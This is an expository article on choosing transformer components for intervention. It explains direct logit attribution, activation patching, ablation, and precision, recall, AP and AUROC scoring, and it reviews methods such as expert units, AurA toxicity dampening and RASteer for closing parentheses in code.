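# Ranking the components of language models for intervention by precision and recall

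## How components add up to a prediction, and how they can be changed

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. The models discussed here are transformers, which compute these scores in a stack of layers, each containing many small units. Attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another, while feed-forward neurons respond to patterns at a single place. When a model keeps making the same mistake, its developers can retrain it, or leave its weights unchanged and strengthen, weaken or replace the output of a few units while it runs. The second approach is much less work, but it requires choosing which units to change.

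Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied seven models, most of which often fail to close three or four nested parentheses in a line of code. One of these, CodeLlama-7b, has 1,024 attention heads and, by their count, 131,072 feed-forward neurons. Their method, RASteer, treats each of these units as a small classifier, ranks the units by how reliably they favour the right token, and amplifies the best ones. Whether this is a sensible way to choose units depends on what it means for a single unit to favour a token, and on how much of that unit's effect carries through to the model's output.

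### The residual stream and the final sum

At each token position, the model maintains a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector standing for that token), and every head and neuron adds its output to it. Most later work relies on the view set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) that the stream does no processing itself, and that its state at any point is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Heads and neurons are the components that researchers score and change.

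An attention head computes a weight for the current position and each position before it, multiplies the stream vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, and adds their weighted average to the stream at the current position:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ and the vectors $x_j$ depend on the text, so a head can add quite different vectors for different prompts. The heads in one layer work in parallel. The usual implementation stacks their results and multiplies them by one joint matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is algebraically identical to each head adding its own output separately.

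A neuron is more rigid. Its output is $m_i(x)\,v_i$, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights and $m_i(x)$ is a number that depends on the input. It can push the stream along one line only, harder or more softly, and backwards if the coefficient is negative. (The published figure of 131,072 neurons looks low, incidentally. It equals 32 layers times the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, whereas a feed-forward layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.)

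After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, an unnormalised score, and a function called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Multiplication distributes over addition, so the logit splits into one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the decomposition, which down to the level of neurons reads

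$$\text{logit}(w) = x^{0}\cdot u_w \;+\; \sum_{\text{heads}} h\cdot u_w \;+\; \sum_{\text{neurons}} m_i\,(v_i\cdot u_w),$$

with $x^0$ for the embedding and $h$ for a head's output at the final position. Each term is a direct contribution: what that component's own output adds to the score of token $w$.

A direct contribution of 3 to a token's logit means little by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The prediction depends on the difference between the right token's logit and those of its rivals, $h\cdot(u_w - u_o)$, and components can produce that difference in combination. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) analyzes a one-layer model with two heads, trained to pick the right one of two names. One head mostly aggregates signals for both names. The other lowers the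 wrong name's logit and slightly raises the right one's. When the two heads' outputs are added, the contributions to the wrong name roughly cancel, leaving the right name with the higher logit. The aggregating head would seem unable to distinguish the names if judged alone, even though the model's answer depends on both heads.

The equation leaves out one step. Before the unembedding, a transformer applies layer normalisation:

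$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. (Llama 2 and many newer models use a variant without the subtraction.) Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations, and one can fold them into the unembedding matrix. Dividing by $\sigma$ is the trouble, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum. The standard workaround is to run the model, note the value of $\sigma$ for that input and treat it as a constant. The decomposition then holds exactly for that run, and since every component shares the same divisor, their order on that input doesn't change.

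Treating the normalisation scale $\sigma$ as fixed stops being accurate once somebody alters a component. Doubling a large output, for example, will usually raise $\sigma$ and so shrink all the other contributions. Many papers leave out the normalisation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) openly omits it, and Rai and colleagues write the logits as the final stream multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix. This is mostly harmless for ranking components, provided that $\gamma$ has been folded into the matrix, but it is a significant approximation when predicting how much an intervention will do.

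### Reading one component's output as token scores

Researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to any vector of the right size, including one from the middle of the network. In a method called the logit lens, they apply it to an intermediate state as if that state were the final one and see which tokens score highest. Results on whole states are mixed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this to drift in how different layers represent the same feature.

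Applying the lens to the output of one head or neuron gives that component's row of direct contributions, with one number per token in the vocabulary. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents this procedure, direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens. I think the complaint about drift is weaker here, because a component's output enters the final sum whatever basis earlier layers use. The number is therefore correct as a term in that sum, but it may not describe the component's function. An early head may write a vector that later heads need but that looks like gibberish when read as a list of tokens.

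This method works well enough for narrowing the search. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to 50 small models that classify elliptic curves. The second layer's feed-forward block made a mean absolute contribution 7.5 times larger than that of individual attention heads, and all the heads together accounted for under 15% of the variance in the logits. The study then examined that block's neurons one by one.

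### Direct contribution and causal effect

The causal effect of a component is the change in the model's output when someone alters the component's activation and lets everything after it recompute. A stripped-down model shows why this can differ from the direct contribution. Suppose there are two layers with one head each, and each head just multiplies the stream by a matrix, $W_1$ or $W_2$. Written out, the logits are

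$$xW_U + xW_1W_U + xW_2W_U + xW_1W_2W_U.$$

The first head's direct contribution is the second term. The fourth term also depends on the first head, because the second head takes the first head's output as input and transforms it again. Deleting the first head therefore removes both terms. If the second term adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit and the fourth subtracts 1.5, the first head's direct contribution is 2.0 but its causal effect is 0.5.

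Such cancellation happens in real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, computed the ratio of direct to total effect for individual nodes, where a node is a component at one token position. The ratio was 5.35 and 12.2 in two of the cases that their approximate method had missed most badly. The median over all nodes was 0, which makes sense because only the stream at the last position feeds the next-token logits. A component's work at an earlier position can affect the output only if a later head moves it to the last position. A score built from direct contributions omits that work, even when it is indispensable.

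### Ways of changing a component

Activation patching is the usual way to measure a causal effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the clean run the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations of the components. In the corrupted run the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the model should answer Rome. In the patched run the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that component carries something about which landmark is in question. With LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the usual measure is

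$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run −2, the component restores a quarter of the difference.

One can also patch the other way, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks. The two directions test different things, so the same component can look vital in one and idle in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this with two toy circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output, and breaking A alone does no visible damage.

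A component's measured causal effect also depends on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark's name with adding random noise to its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in feed-forward effects was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap, and in GPT-2 small the two methods picked out different sets of heads. The measured effect also depends on the metric, which may not fit the behaviour. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues that scoring single tokens is often too narrow for behaviours like instruction following, where no one token is the right answer.

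Ablation changes a component's output without needing a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses the logit lens and then ablation on a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. When their outputs are projected through the unembedding matrix, certain heads appear to lower the logits of digits already present in a given column. The study then mean-ablates such heads and measures how much the logits of illegal placements change. I think this is the right order, because the logit lens supplies a hypothesis that ablation can test.

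The test can underestimate how much a component matters in ordinary operation, though, because some models contain backup heads. These heads contribute little until another head fails, and then take over part of its task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70% of the ablated component's contribution, so the measured effect was only about 30% of that contribution.

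Patching and ablation are mainly tools for finding out what a component does. To improve a model's answers, researchers more often amplify. Scaling multiplies a component's output by a factor $\alpha$ before it enters the stream, so that $\alpha = 0$ is zero ablation and $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing; Rai and colleagues tried values from 1.1 to 2.0. If the normalisation stays fixed and later components don't react, the logit of every token $w$ changes by

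$$(\alpha - 1)\, h\cdot u_w.$$

Scaling up a component therefore raises every token it was already raising, including wrong ones. The gap between the right token and a rival $o$ changes by $(\alpha-1)\,h\cdot(u_w-u_o)$, so amplification helps against that rival when the component contributes more to the right token than to the rival, even slightly, and hurts when it contributes less.

To use a steering vector, the researcher picks a direction in the residual stream, such as one associated with honesty or positive sentiment, and adds the same vector for every prompt. This suits a general trait. Rai and colleagues decided against it for parentheses because the right answer varies with the prompt and matters only at certain positions, and no single direction represents "the correct number of brackets". Scaling avoids this problem because the component's output already varies with the input,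 and the researcher only amplifies it.

### Why researchers don't simply patch everything

The obvious way to choose components is to measure the causal effect of each one, which takes a separate run of the model for every combination of component and prompt. This is manageable for attention heads alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) puts the number of evaluations at layers times heads per layer, and cites an early study that tested all 144 heads of the model BERT. Adding neurons makes the number far larger. CodeLlama-7b has 132,096 heads and neurons by the published count, so a full sweep with 350 prompts (the size of one of the training sets in *Failure by Interference*) takes about 46 million runs. Measuring effects at each token position raises the number again. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for the 70-billion-parameter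 model Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing combinations would add still more runs. The 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b alone make more than half a million pairs, and backup heads show up properly only when a researcher disables both members of a pair.

Attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues refined, takes less compute than patching each node. It uses gradients to approximate the effect of every node from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It misses some important nodes, partly because of the cancellation described above, and its top candidates still need to be checked by real patching. When Rai and colleagues built a ranking by patching to compare with their own, they patched only the heads because including the neurons would have taken too much compute.

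Direct contributions take very little compute by comparison. One run per prompt gives the output of every component, and a matrix multiplication turns each output into token scores. Ranking the components still requires reducing thousands of these readings per component, taken across many prompts, to a single number.

### Precision, recall and F1

The measures that researchers use for this come from the evaluation of classifiers. For example, a customs dog might sniff 200 suitcases, 20 of which contain contraband, and bark at 25 of them.

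| | Contraband | No contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Dog barks | 15 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false positives, FP) |
| Dog stays quiet | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 170 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is the share of barks that were right, and recall the share of contraband that the dog found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75.$$

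F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\cdot 0.60\cdot 0.75}{1.35} \approx 0.67.$$

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two figures. A dog that barks at every suitcase has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. Accuracy wouldn't help here, since a dog that never barks is correct for 90% of the suitcases.

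Precision also depends on the share of suitcases that contain contraband. If half of them do, the same dog's precision rises to about 0.93, because there are fewer suitcases without contraband for it to bark at by mistake. Its recall stays at 0.75. Precision and F1 are therefore not comparable between test sets with different mixes of positive and negative cases.

Studies that measure a component's precision and recall over a set of prompts differ in what they count as a positive. Some count a strong response to the input as a sign that it contains some concept. Researchers doing this often prefer average precision or AUROC, because these need no fixed threshold. Others count a positive when the component's output gives some token a high logit, which is the definition RASteer uses. Either way, a positive is all or nothing, whereas a component pushes each token by some amount, and this difference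 matters for intervention. For example, a head might add 5 to the right token's logit and 4 to a wrong token's on every prompt. If both count as positives, the head's precision is poor, yet doubling its output would still raise the right token's logit by one point more than the wrong token's.

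## Scoring components by what they detect in the input

The older way of treating a component as a classifier tests how well its activation detects a concept in the input. A researcher collects texts that contain the concept, such as birds or insults, and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them and records how strongly the component responds to each. The activation is the classifier's score, and the presence or absence of the concept is the label. A neuron that responds strongly to nearly every text about birds and weakly to everything else counts as a good bird detector, regardless of what it adds to the residual stream or which tokens it promotes.

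### Average precision and AUROC

Average precision and AUROC don't require a fixed threshold because they score the whole ranking that the activations produce. Suppose a neuron has the activations shown for these six sentences, and we move a threshold down the list one sentence at a time.

| Sentence | Activation | Bird? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wren nested in the shed | 4.1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
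| Two geese crossed the road | 3.2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The plane landed at dawn | 2.7 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| She fed the parrot | 1.9 | yes | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Rain fell all week | 0.8 | no | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| He paid the rent | 0.3 | no | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. In practice it is a sum over the ranked list, where each step down counts only as much as it raises recall:

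$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n = \tfrac{1}{3}(1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) \approx 0.92.$$

AUROC is the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The three bird sentences and three others make nine pairs of a positive and a negative. The neuron orders every pair correctly except one, where the plane sentence gets a higher activation than the parrot sentence, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

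If we replace each non-bird sentence with ten that get the same activation, the neuron hasn't changed, but ten false alarms now rank above the parrot sentence instead of one. Precision at that point falls from 3/4 to 3/13, and AP drops to 0.74. AUROC stays at 0.89, because 80 of the 90 pairs are in the right order, the same proportion as before. AP depends on the ratio of positives to negatives because precision does. AUROC uses the false positive rate, which divides the false alarms by the number of negatives, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, a useless neuron on a large dataset has an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the ratio, but an AP roughly equal to the share of positives.

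AP also gives more weight to correct rankings at the top of the list. If the three positives rank first, second and last, AUROC is 0.67 and AP is 0.83. If they rank second, third and fourth, AUROC is still 0.67 but AP falls to 0.64. Someone who plans to intervene on a concept might prefer either behaviour. Both measures depend only on the order of the activations, so a neuron whose activation barely varies can score as well as one whose activation varies widely.

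### Expert units

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) computed average precision (AP) for the individual units of ten pretrained transformers. It defined each of 1,641 concepts by example, using 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained the concept and 100 to 1,000 that did not. The sentences came from a Wikipedia dataset that marks the dictionary sense of one word in each sentence. For 1,344 concepts, the negative sentences lacked the word. For the other 297, they contained the same word with another meaning, so a unit scored well only if it distinguished, for example, a written note from a musical one.

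A unit has one activation per token, and sentences vary in length. Suau and colleagues therefore kept only each unit's highest activation in each sentence (max-pooling) and ranked the sentences by it. Units with a high AP for a concept are called its expert units. They searched 414,720 units in GPT2-L, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This counts every output of four linear layers in each block, so it is more than twice the number of feed-forward neurons.

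Max-pooling allows a single token to determine the score. A unit that responds only to the word "bird" will look like an excellent detector of birds if none of the negative sentences contain the word. The results suggest this happens often. In GPT2-L, 202 of the 1,344 easier concepts had a unit with an AP of at least 0.997, but only 10 of the 297 harder ones had a unit that reached even 0.985.

Suau and colleagues also proposed measuring a model's general ability by the share of concepts that have such a unit. This share correlated with scores on standard language benchmarks, with an average $r^2$ of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for model size. However, most of these correlations are based on five models, and Suau and colleagues chose the AP thresholds to maximize the correlation.

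Intervention is the more lasting part of this work. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, take the $k$ units with the highest AP for a concept $c$ and fix each one, at every token and for any input, to its average over the sentences that contain the concept:

$$z_m := \mathbb{E}[\,z_m \mid c \text{ present}\,] \quad \text{for the top } k \text{ units } m.$$

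$z_m$ here is the highest activation in a sentence, so this holds the unit at a level it would normally reach only at its peak.

Why should forcing a detector on make the model write about the thing detected? Their argument starts from the identity

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x),$$

where $x$ is a text. To write fluently about birds, a model needs a sense of which texts are plausible, $p(x)$, and of which texts are about birds, $p(c \mid x)$. Earlier methods supplied the second factor from a separate network, while Suau and colleagues hypothesised that the expert units already supply it. They also point out that a language model reads its own output as it goes, so text about football makes further football words likely. Turning on the football units imitates a prompt about football.

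The score doesn't test this explanation, plausible as it is. AP depends only on a unit's activation, not on the vector the unit writes. Two neurons with identical activations and opposite output vectors get the same AP, even though one might make bird words more likely and the other less likely. The 2020 study also found more concept-detecting units in the early layers of GPT2-L than in the late ones, so many later components can transform what those units write. A high AP therefore doesn't guarantee a useful causal effect. To test for one, researchers have to change the units and read the text the model generates.

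Fixing more units changed the generated text. With the prompt "Once upon a time" and the concept "bird", GPT2-L wrote nothing about birds when 40 units were fixed, mentioned house sparrows at 60 and described chicken-like wings at 80. At 200 units, 0.048% of those searched, it mostly repeated the word "bird". Suau and colleagues interpret this as $p(c \mid x)$ overwhelming $p(x)$. The quality of the best detector seems to matter too. For "smoke", whose best unit had an AP of 0.9999, fixing 60 units gave readable text about smoke. For one sense of "work", whose best unit had an AP of only 0.85, the model didn't mention the concept at 40 units and kept repeating the word at 100. These are selected examples, though, so they don't establish a relation between AP and success.

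For a quantitative test on gender, Suau and colleagues gave a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 about a thousand openings such as "The nurse said that". They raised $k$ until the model was as likely to continue with "she" or "her" as with "he" or "his". Inducing "woman" took a median of 15 units, and inducing "man" about 4. They report that as few as 3 units can be enough to steer this model. Prompts with a stronger initial bias generally needed more units. Of the 16 prompts that took more than 20 units to reach parity when inducing "man", 15 were about nurses.

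The text also stayed more natural than with FUDGE, which adjusts the output probabilities using a separately trained network. Median perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was 69.5 at parity for "woman", compared with 85.4 for FUDGE.

To check the ranking, Suau and colleagues fixed the top 30 units, then the next 30 instead, and so on down the list. They also tried ten random sets of 30. The top 30 raised the probability of the intended pronoun the most, and the effect tended to shrink further down the list, but it rose again at ranks 121–150 for one prompt and 91–120 for the other. They suggest that the top 30 may have missed some good units, or that units should be chosen jointly. With only two prompts, the test supports AP as a rough guide but provides little evidence about the order of individual units.

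Suau and colleagues estimate that ranking GPT-2's units with 1,500 sentences takes about 37 seconds on one graphics processor, including the time to compute every unit's AP. The units could be used to introduce a concept into the model's writing, but setting them to zero didn't remove it.

### Turning units down

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, returned to that failure with toxic language as the concept. They scored the units outside the attention blocks on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia, this time by AUROC. A unit that can't distinguish the two kinds of comment has an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset, while its AP depends on the share of toxic comments and would be about 0.2 here. When they ranked the units of MPT-7B by each measure and zeroed the top ones, the results were similar. Ranking units on a single dataset doesn't require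 a fixed chance level, but the method they eventually built depends on it.

The first intervention set the top units to zero. On MPT-7B, zeroing a small number of them lowered toxicity a little. Beyond about 2,000 units, both toxicity and perplexity on Wikipedia text began to rise, so the model was getting worse overall.

Uniform dampening, which multiplies every selected unit by the same constant between 0 and 1, is gentler because part of the signal gets through. With a factor of 0.5, Suau and colleagues could change up to about 4,000 units of MPT-7B, and the best combination cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 while raising perplexity by 0.92. When they dampened random sets of units in five control runs, perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed. This is good evidence that AUROC picks out units that matter for toxic output, because it rules out the possibility that dampening any set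 of that size would have reduced toxicity. The control only tests the set as a whole, so many of the selected units could still contribute nothing.

Dampening leaves two numbers to tune for each model, the number of units and the factor. AurA, short for AUROC adaptation, removes both. It selects every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 and multiplies its activation by

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5).$$

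A unit with an AUROC of 0.5 (chance) keeps its full activation, one at 0.75 keeps half, and a perfect detector keeps none. The bird neuron from the six sentences has an AUROC of 0.89, so it would keep 22%. The strongest toxicity units in the models that Suau and colleagues tested had factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, corresponding to AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.9.

AurA can safely select every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 because it dampens each one according to how far its AUROC exceeds that threshold. About half of all irrelevant units will exceed it by chance, but with 500 positives and 2,000 negatives, chance rarely moves AUROC by more than about 0.03, so an irrelevant unit almost always keeps at least 94% of its activation. On MPT-7B, zeroing every unit above 0.5 raised perplexity past 1,000, as did dampening them all by the best constant factor. AurA changed the same units but raised perplexity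 by only 0.34, and it cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8.

The multiplication happens before the unit's nonlinearity, so a neuron's output doesn't shrink in exact proportion, whereas it would if the output were scaled directly. But a developer can build the change into the weights once, by multiplying one row of a matrix and one bias per unit, and the altered model then runs at the same speed as the original.

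Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and measured the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier labeled at least one continuation toxic. The table gives the reduction in that share and the change in perplexity on Wikipedia for four of the models.

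| Model | Zeroing: toxicity cut | Zeroing: perplexity | AurA: toxicity cut | AurA: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.1× | −0.01 | 2.1× | +0.52 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1× | +0.06 | 1.8× | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 2.9× | +1.94 | 1.7× | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7× | +0.54 | 2.2× | +0.72 |

AurA's headline result is on Mistral-7B, where it cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. Zeroing did better on that model, cutting toxicity more and raising perplexity less. Zeroing also cut toxicity more than AurA on Llama 2, but it lowered the average score on five common-sense benchmarks by four points, while AurA raised it slightly. On the other five models, zeroing barely reduced toxicity.

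The comparison favours zeroing somewhat, because Suau and colleagues tried many values of $k$ on each model and reported the one with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by less than 2. They did no such search for AurA. They point out that Mistral and Llama 2 use SwiGLU feed-forward layers, unlike the other models, but they didn't test whether this causes the difference. A developer who has one model and time to tune might reasonably choose zeroing. AurA's advantage is that it worked on all seven models without tuning.

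AurA degrades the model in ways that Wikipedia perplexity doesn't capture. Human raters compared continuations with and without AurA and judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%. They also found it less coherent with the prompt in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. AurA lowered Falcon-7B's score on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of the drop came from strict marking, since the altered model tended to answer in full sentences, but about nine points of it remained after Suau and colleagues accepted such answers.

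The method also depends on the labels, because it can only score a unit for a concept that the dataset contains. When a prompt told Falcon-7B-instruct to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish" person, AurA only reduced toxicity from 0.77 to 0.70. The comments used for scoring the units were examples of toxic language, which may not cover foolishness or bad ethics.

### Scores for recent models, and for heads and layers

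Researchers still use both measures on neurons. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks feed-forward neurons by AP and cites the 2020 study for the approach, but uses each neuron's activation at the last token of the sentence instead of its highest activation across the sentence. This makes it harder for a neuron to score well by responding to one telltale word in the middle.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies AUROC to protein language models, which are trained on chains of amino acids instead of text. In a gated feed-forward layer such as SwiGLU, a neuron can respond to a concept with a strongly negative activation. Its AUROC might then be 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 but would put the neuron near the bottom of a ranking. The study therefore uses 1 − AUROC for neurons whose activations are mostly negative. AurA doesn't make this correction and leaves all units with an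 AUROC below 0.5 unchanged.

The same study assigns each neuron to the concept that gives it the highest AUROC. Trying many concepts inflates this score, so as a check the study repeats the calculation with randomly sampled tokens in place of the concept's tokens and records each neuron's highest AUROC.

An attention head is harder to score in this way because it outputs a vector, which has to be converted to a number before heads can be ranked. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making models' answers more truthful, does this with a probe, a linear classifier trained to separate true from false statements using one head's output. It ranks the heads by the accuracy of their probes and, while the model writes, shifts the outputs of the best ones along a fixed direction associated with truth. The classifier being scored is the head plus its probe, so a high score means that the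 probe can extract the information from the head's output. This is a weaker claim than saying that the head itself responds to truth.

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, choose heads by AUROC to catch errors in reasoning. They have a model solve the same problem several times, keep problems with both right and wrong solutions, and compute for each head the difference between its average output in the two. The main directions of these differences over many problems form the head's error subspace. If the rows of $B$ span that subspace, $a_t$ is the head's output at token $t$ and $\mu_c$ its average over correct solutions, the score is

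$$d_t = \lVert B\,(a_t - \mu_c)\rVert^2.$$

The average of $d_t$ over a solution should be higher when the final answer is wrong. Li and colleagues rank the heads by the AUROC of this average on problems not used to find the subspace. Holding out problems matters because a subspace fitted to a few hundred solutions can separate those same solutions by chance. They keep only the top one or three heads. During generation, whenever a chosen head's $d_t$ exceeds a threshold set from correct solutions, they subtract some or all of the deviation that lies in the error subspace.

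With steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 53.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, up from 47.8%, and Gemma-4-E4b-it scored 64.8%, up from 61.4%. Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues adapted to the same task, reached 49.8% and 64.6%. The differences are modest, and for both models the 95% confidence intervals with and without steering overlap on all four benchmarks. This doesn't rule out an effect, but the paper doesn't report a paired comparison on the same problems, which would have been more informative. The 53.0% is also the best result from a sweep of six settings on MATH-500 itself. Two settings reached it, and the other four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. Li and colleagues also don't compare their heads with heads chosen in some other way, so it's unclear how much the AUROC ranking contributes to the gain.

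*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 to choose whole layers. The steering vector for each layer is the average activation on prompts where the model shows some behaviour, minus the average on prompts where it doesn't. The method uses this vector to classify the same prompts, and steers at a layer only if the F1 exceeds 0.7. It sets the strength of steering at each token as high as possible without pushing the activation outside the range typical of the desired behaviour.

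An F1 threshold of 0.7 is fairly easy to pass. A classifier that labels every prompt positive has an F1 of 0.67 if half the prompts are positive, and 0.82 if 70% are. Scoring the vector on the same data that produced it makes passing even easier. But the filter may not need to be strict, because layers whose vectors were only moderately good classifiers were apparently still worth steering. When Vogels and colleagues varied the threshold on Gemma-2-2B over five datasets, steering became less effective above about 0.8, which they attribute to too few interventions being left.

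## Scoring components by the tokens they promote

A detection score depends on when a component responds, regardless of how its output affects the prediction. Rai and colleagues instead score the output by projecting it through the unembedding matrix and checking whether it promotes the correct next token. This requires prompts with exactly one correct next token. Unfinished lines of Python with missing parentheses come close, because the syntax determines how many are missing.

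### The parentheses task

Each prompt is a comment followed by an incomplete line of Python, for example:

```
#print the string 412
print(str(str(412
```

The right continuation is three closing parentheses. The tokenizers of all seven models have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses and split longer runs into several of these tokens. That gives four sub-tasks, each with its own right token: `)`, `))`, `)))` or `))))`. A model could write `))` twice where it needs four, but Rai and colleagues found that models which don't follow their tokenizer's grouping hardly ever succeed.

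The comment matters because without it the model could reasonably continue the number with more digits. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) found this in an earlier study of the same problem, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*.

For each sub-task, Rai and colleagues generated 350 training prompts, 150 development prompts and 150 test prompts, with a random number between 100 and 999 in each. They computed the scores on the training prompts and kept the other two sets for tuning and testing the intervention. Before any intervention, the models had these accuracies:

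| Model | `)` | `))` | `)))` | `))))` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

(The main text of the paper gives every model 100% on the first two sub-tasks, which overlooks CodeLlama's 99%.)

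Of these 28 figures, 23 are within two points of 0% or 100%. This is less surprising given that the prompts within a sub-task differ only in the three-digit number, so each score describes a component's behaviour in one situation, repeated with different numbers. The length of the prompt and the number of calls to `str` also increase with the number of missing parentheses, so a component could score well by tracking either of those instead.

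The prompts in the earlier study were more varied. Miller and colleagues wrote 168 of them for CodeLlama-7b alone, with two, three or four missing parentheses. They nested calls to `str`, `list` and `set`, used between 2 and 12 opening parentheses, and often closed some of these within the prompt, so the model had to work out how many remained. CodeLlama got 88% of the prompts right. It made mistakes only on prompts that needed three closing parentheses and had nine to eleven opening ones.

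Miller and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the right token minus its contribution to the token with one parenthesis fewer. Two heads stood out, L30H0 (head 0 in layer 30) and L27H24. Both mostly attended to the innermost function call that was still open. L30H0 promoted the right number of parentheses in all three cases, but L27H24 promoted `))` regardless of how many were missing, so it helped when the answer was two and hurt when it was three or four. Miller and colleagues proposed to test whether suppressing such imprecise heads would make the model more accurate. RASteer instead amplifies the reliable ones.

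The earlier study's measure compares the right token with only one rival. When four parentheses are missing, it compares `))))` with `)))`, so we can't tell from L27H24's negative value that the head favours `))`. The later study compares all four tokens.

### Algorithm 1: the right token against its three rivals

Let $\ell_w$ be a component's direct contribution to the logit of token $w$ at the last position of the prompt. Under Algorithm 1, the component is correct on a prompt if

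$$\ell_t \;\ge\; \max_{o\,\in\,T_{\text{neg}}} \ell_o,$$

where $t$ is the right token and $T_{\text{neg}}$ contains the other three parenthesis tokens. Its accuracy on a sub-task is the share of training prompts on which this holds.

High accuracy on a single sub-task is weak evidence that a component's output depends on the prompt. A head that favours `))` on every prompt, as L27H24 seems to, gets 100% on one sub-task and 0% on the other three. Rai and colleagues therefore say a component has a "sound mechanism" only if it reaches at least 70% on more than one sub-task, which requires its output to change with the prompt. L30H0 gets almost 100% on all four, compared with an average of 96% for the whole of CodeLlama.

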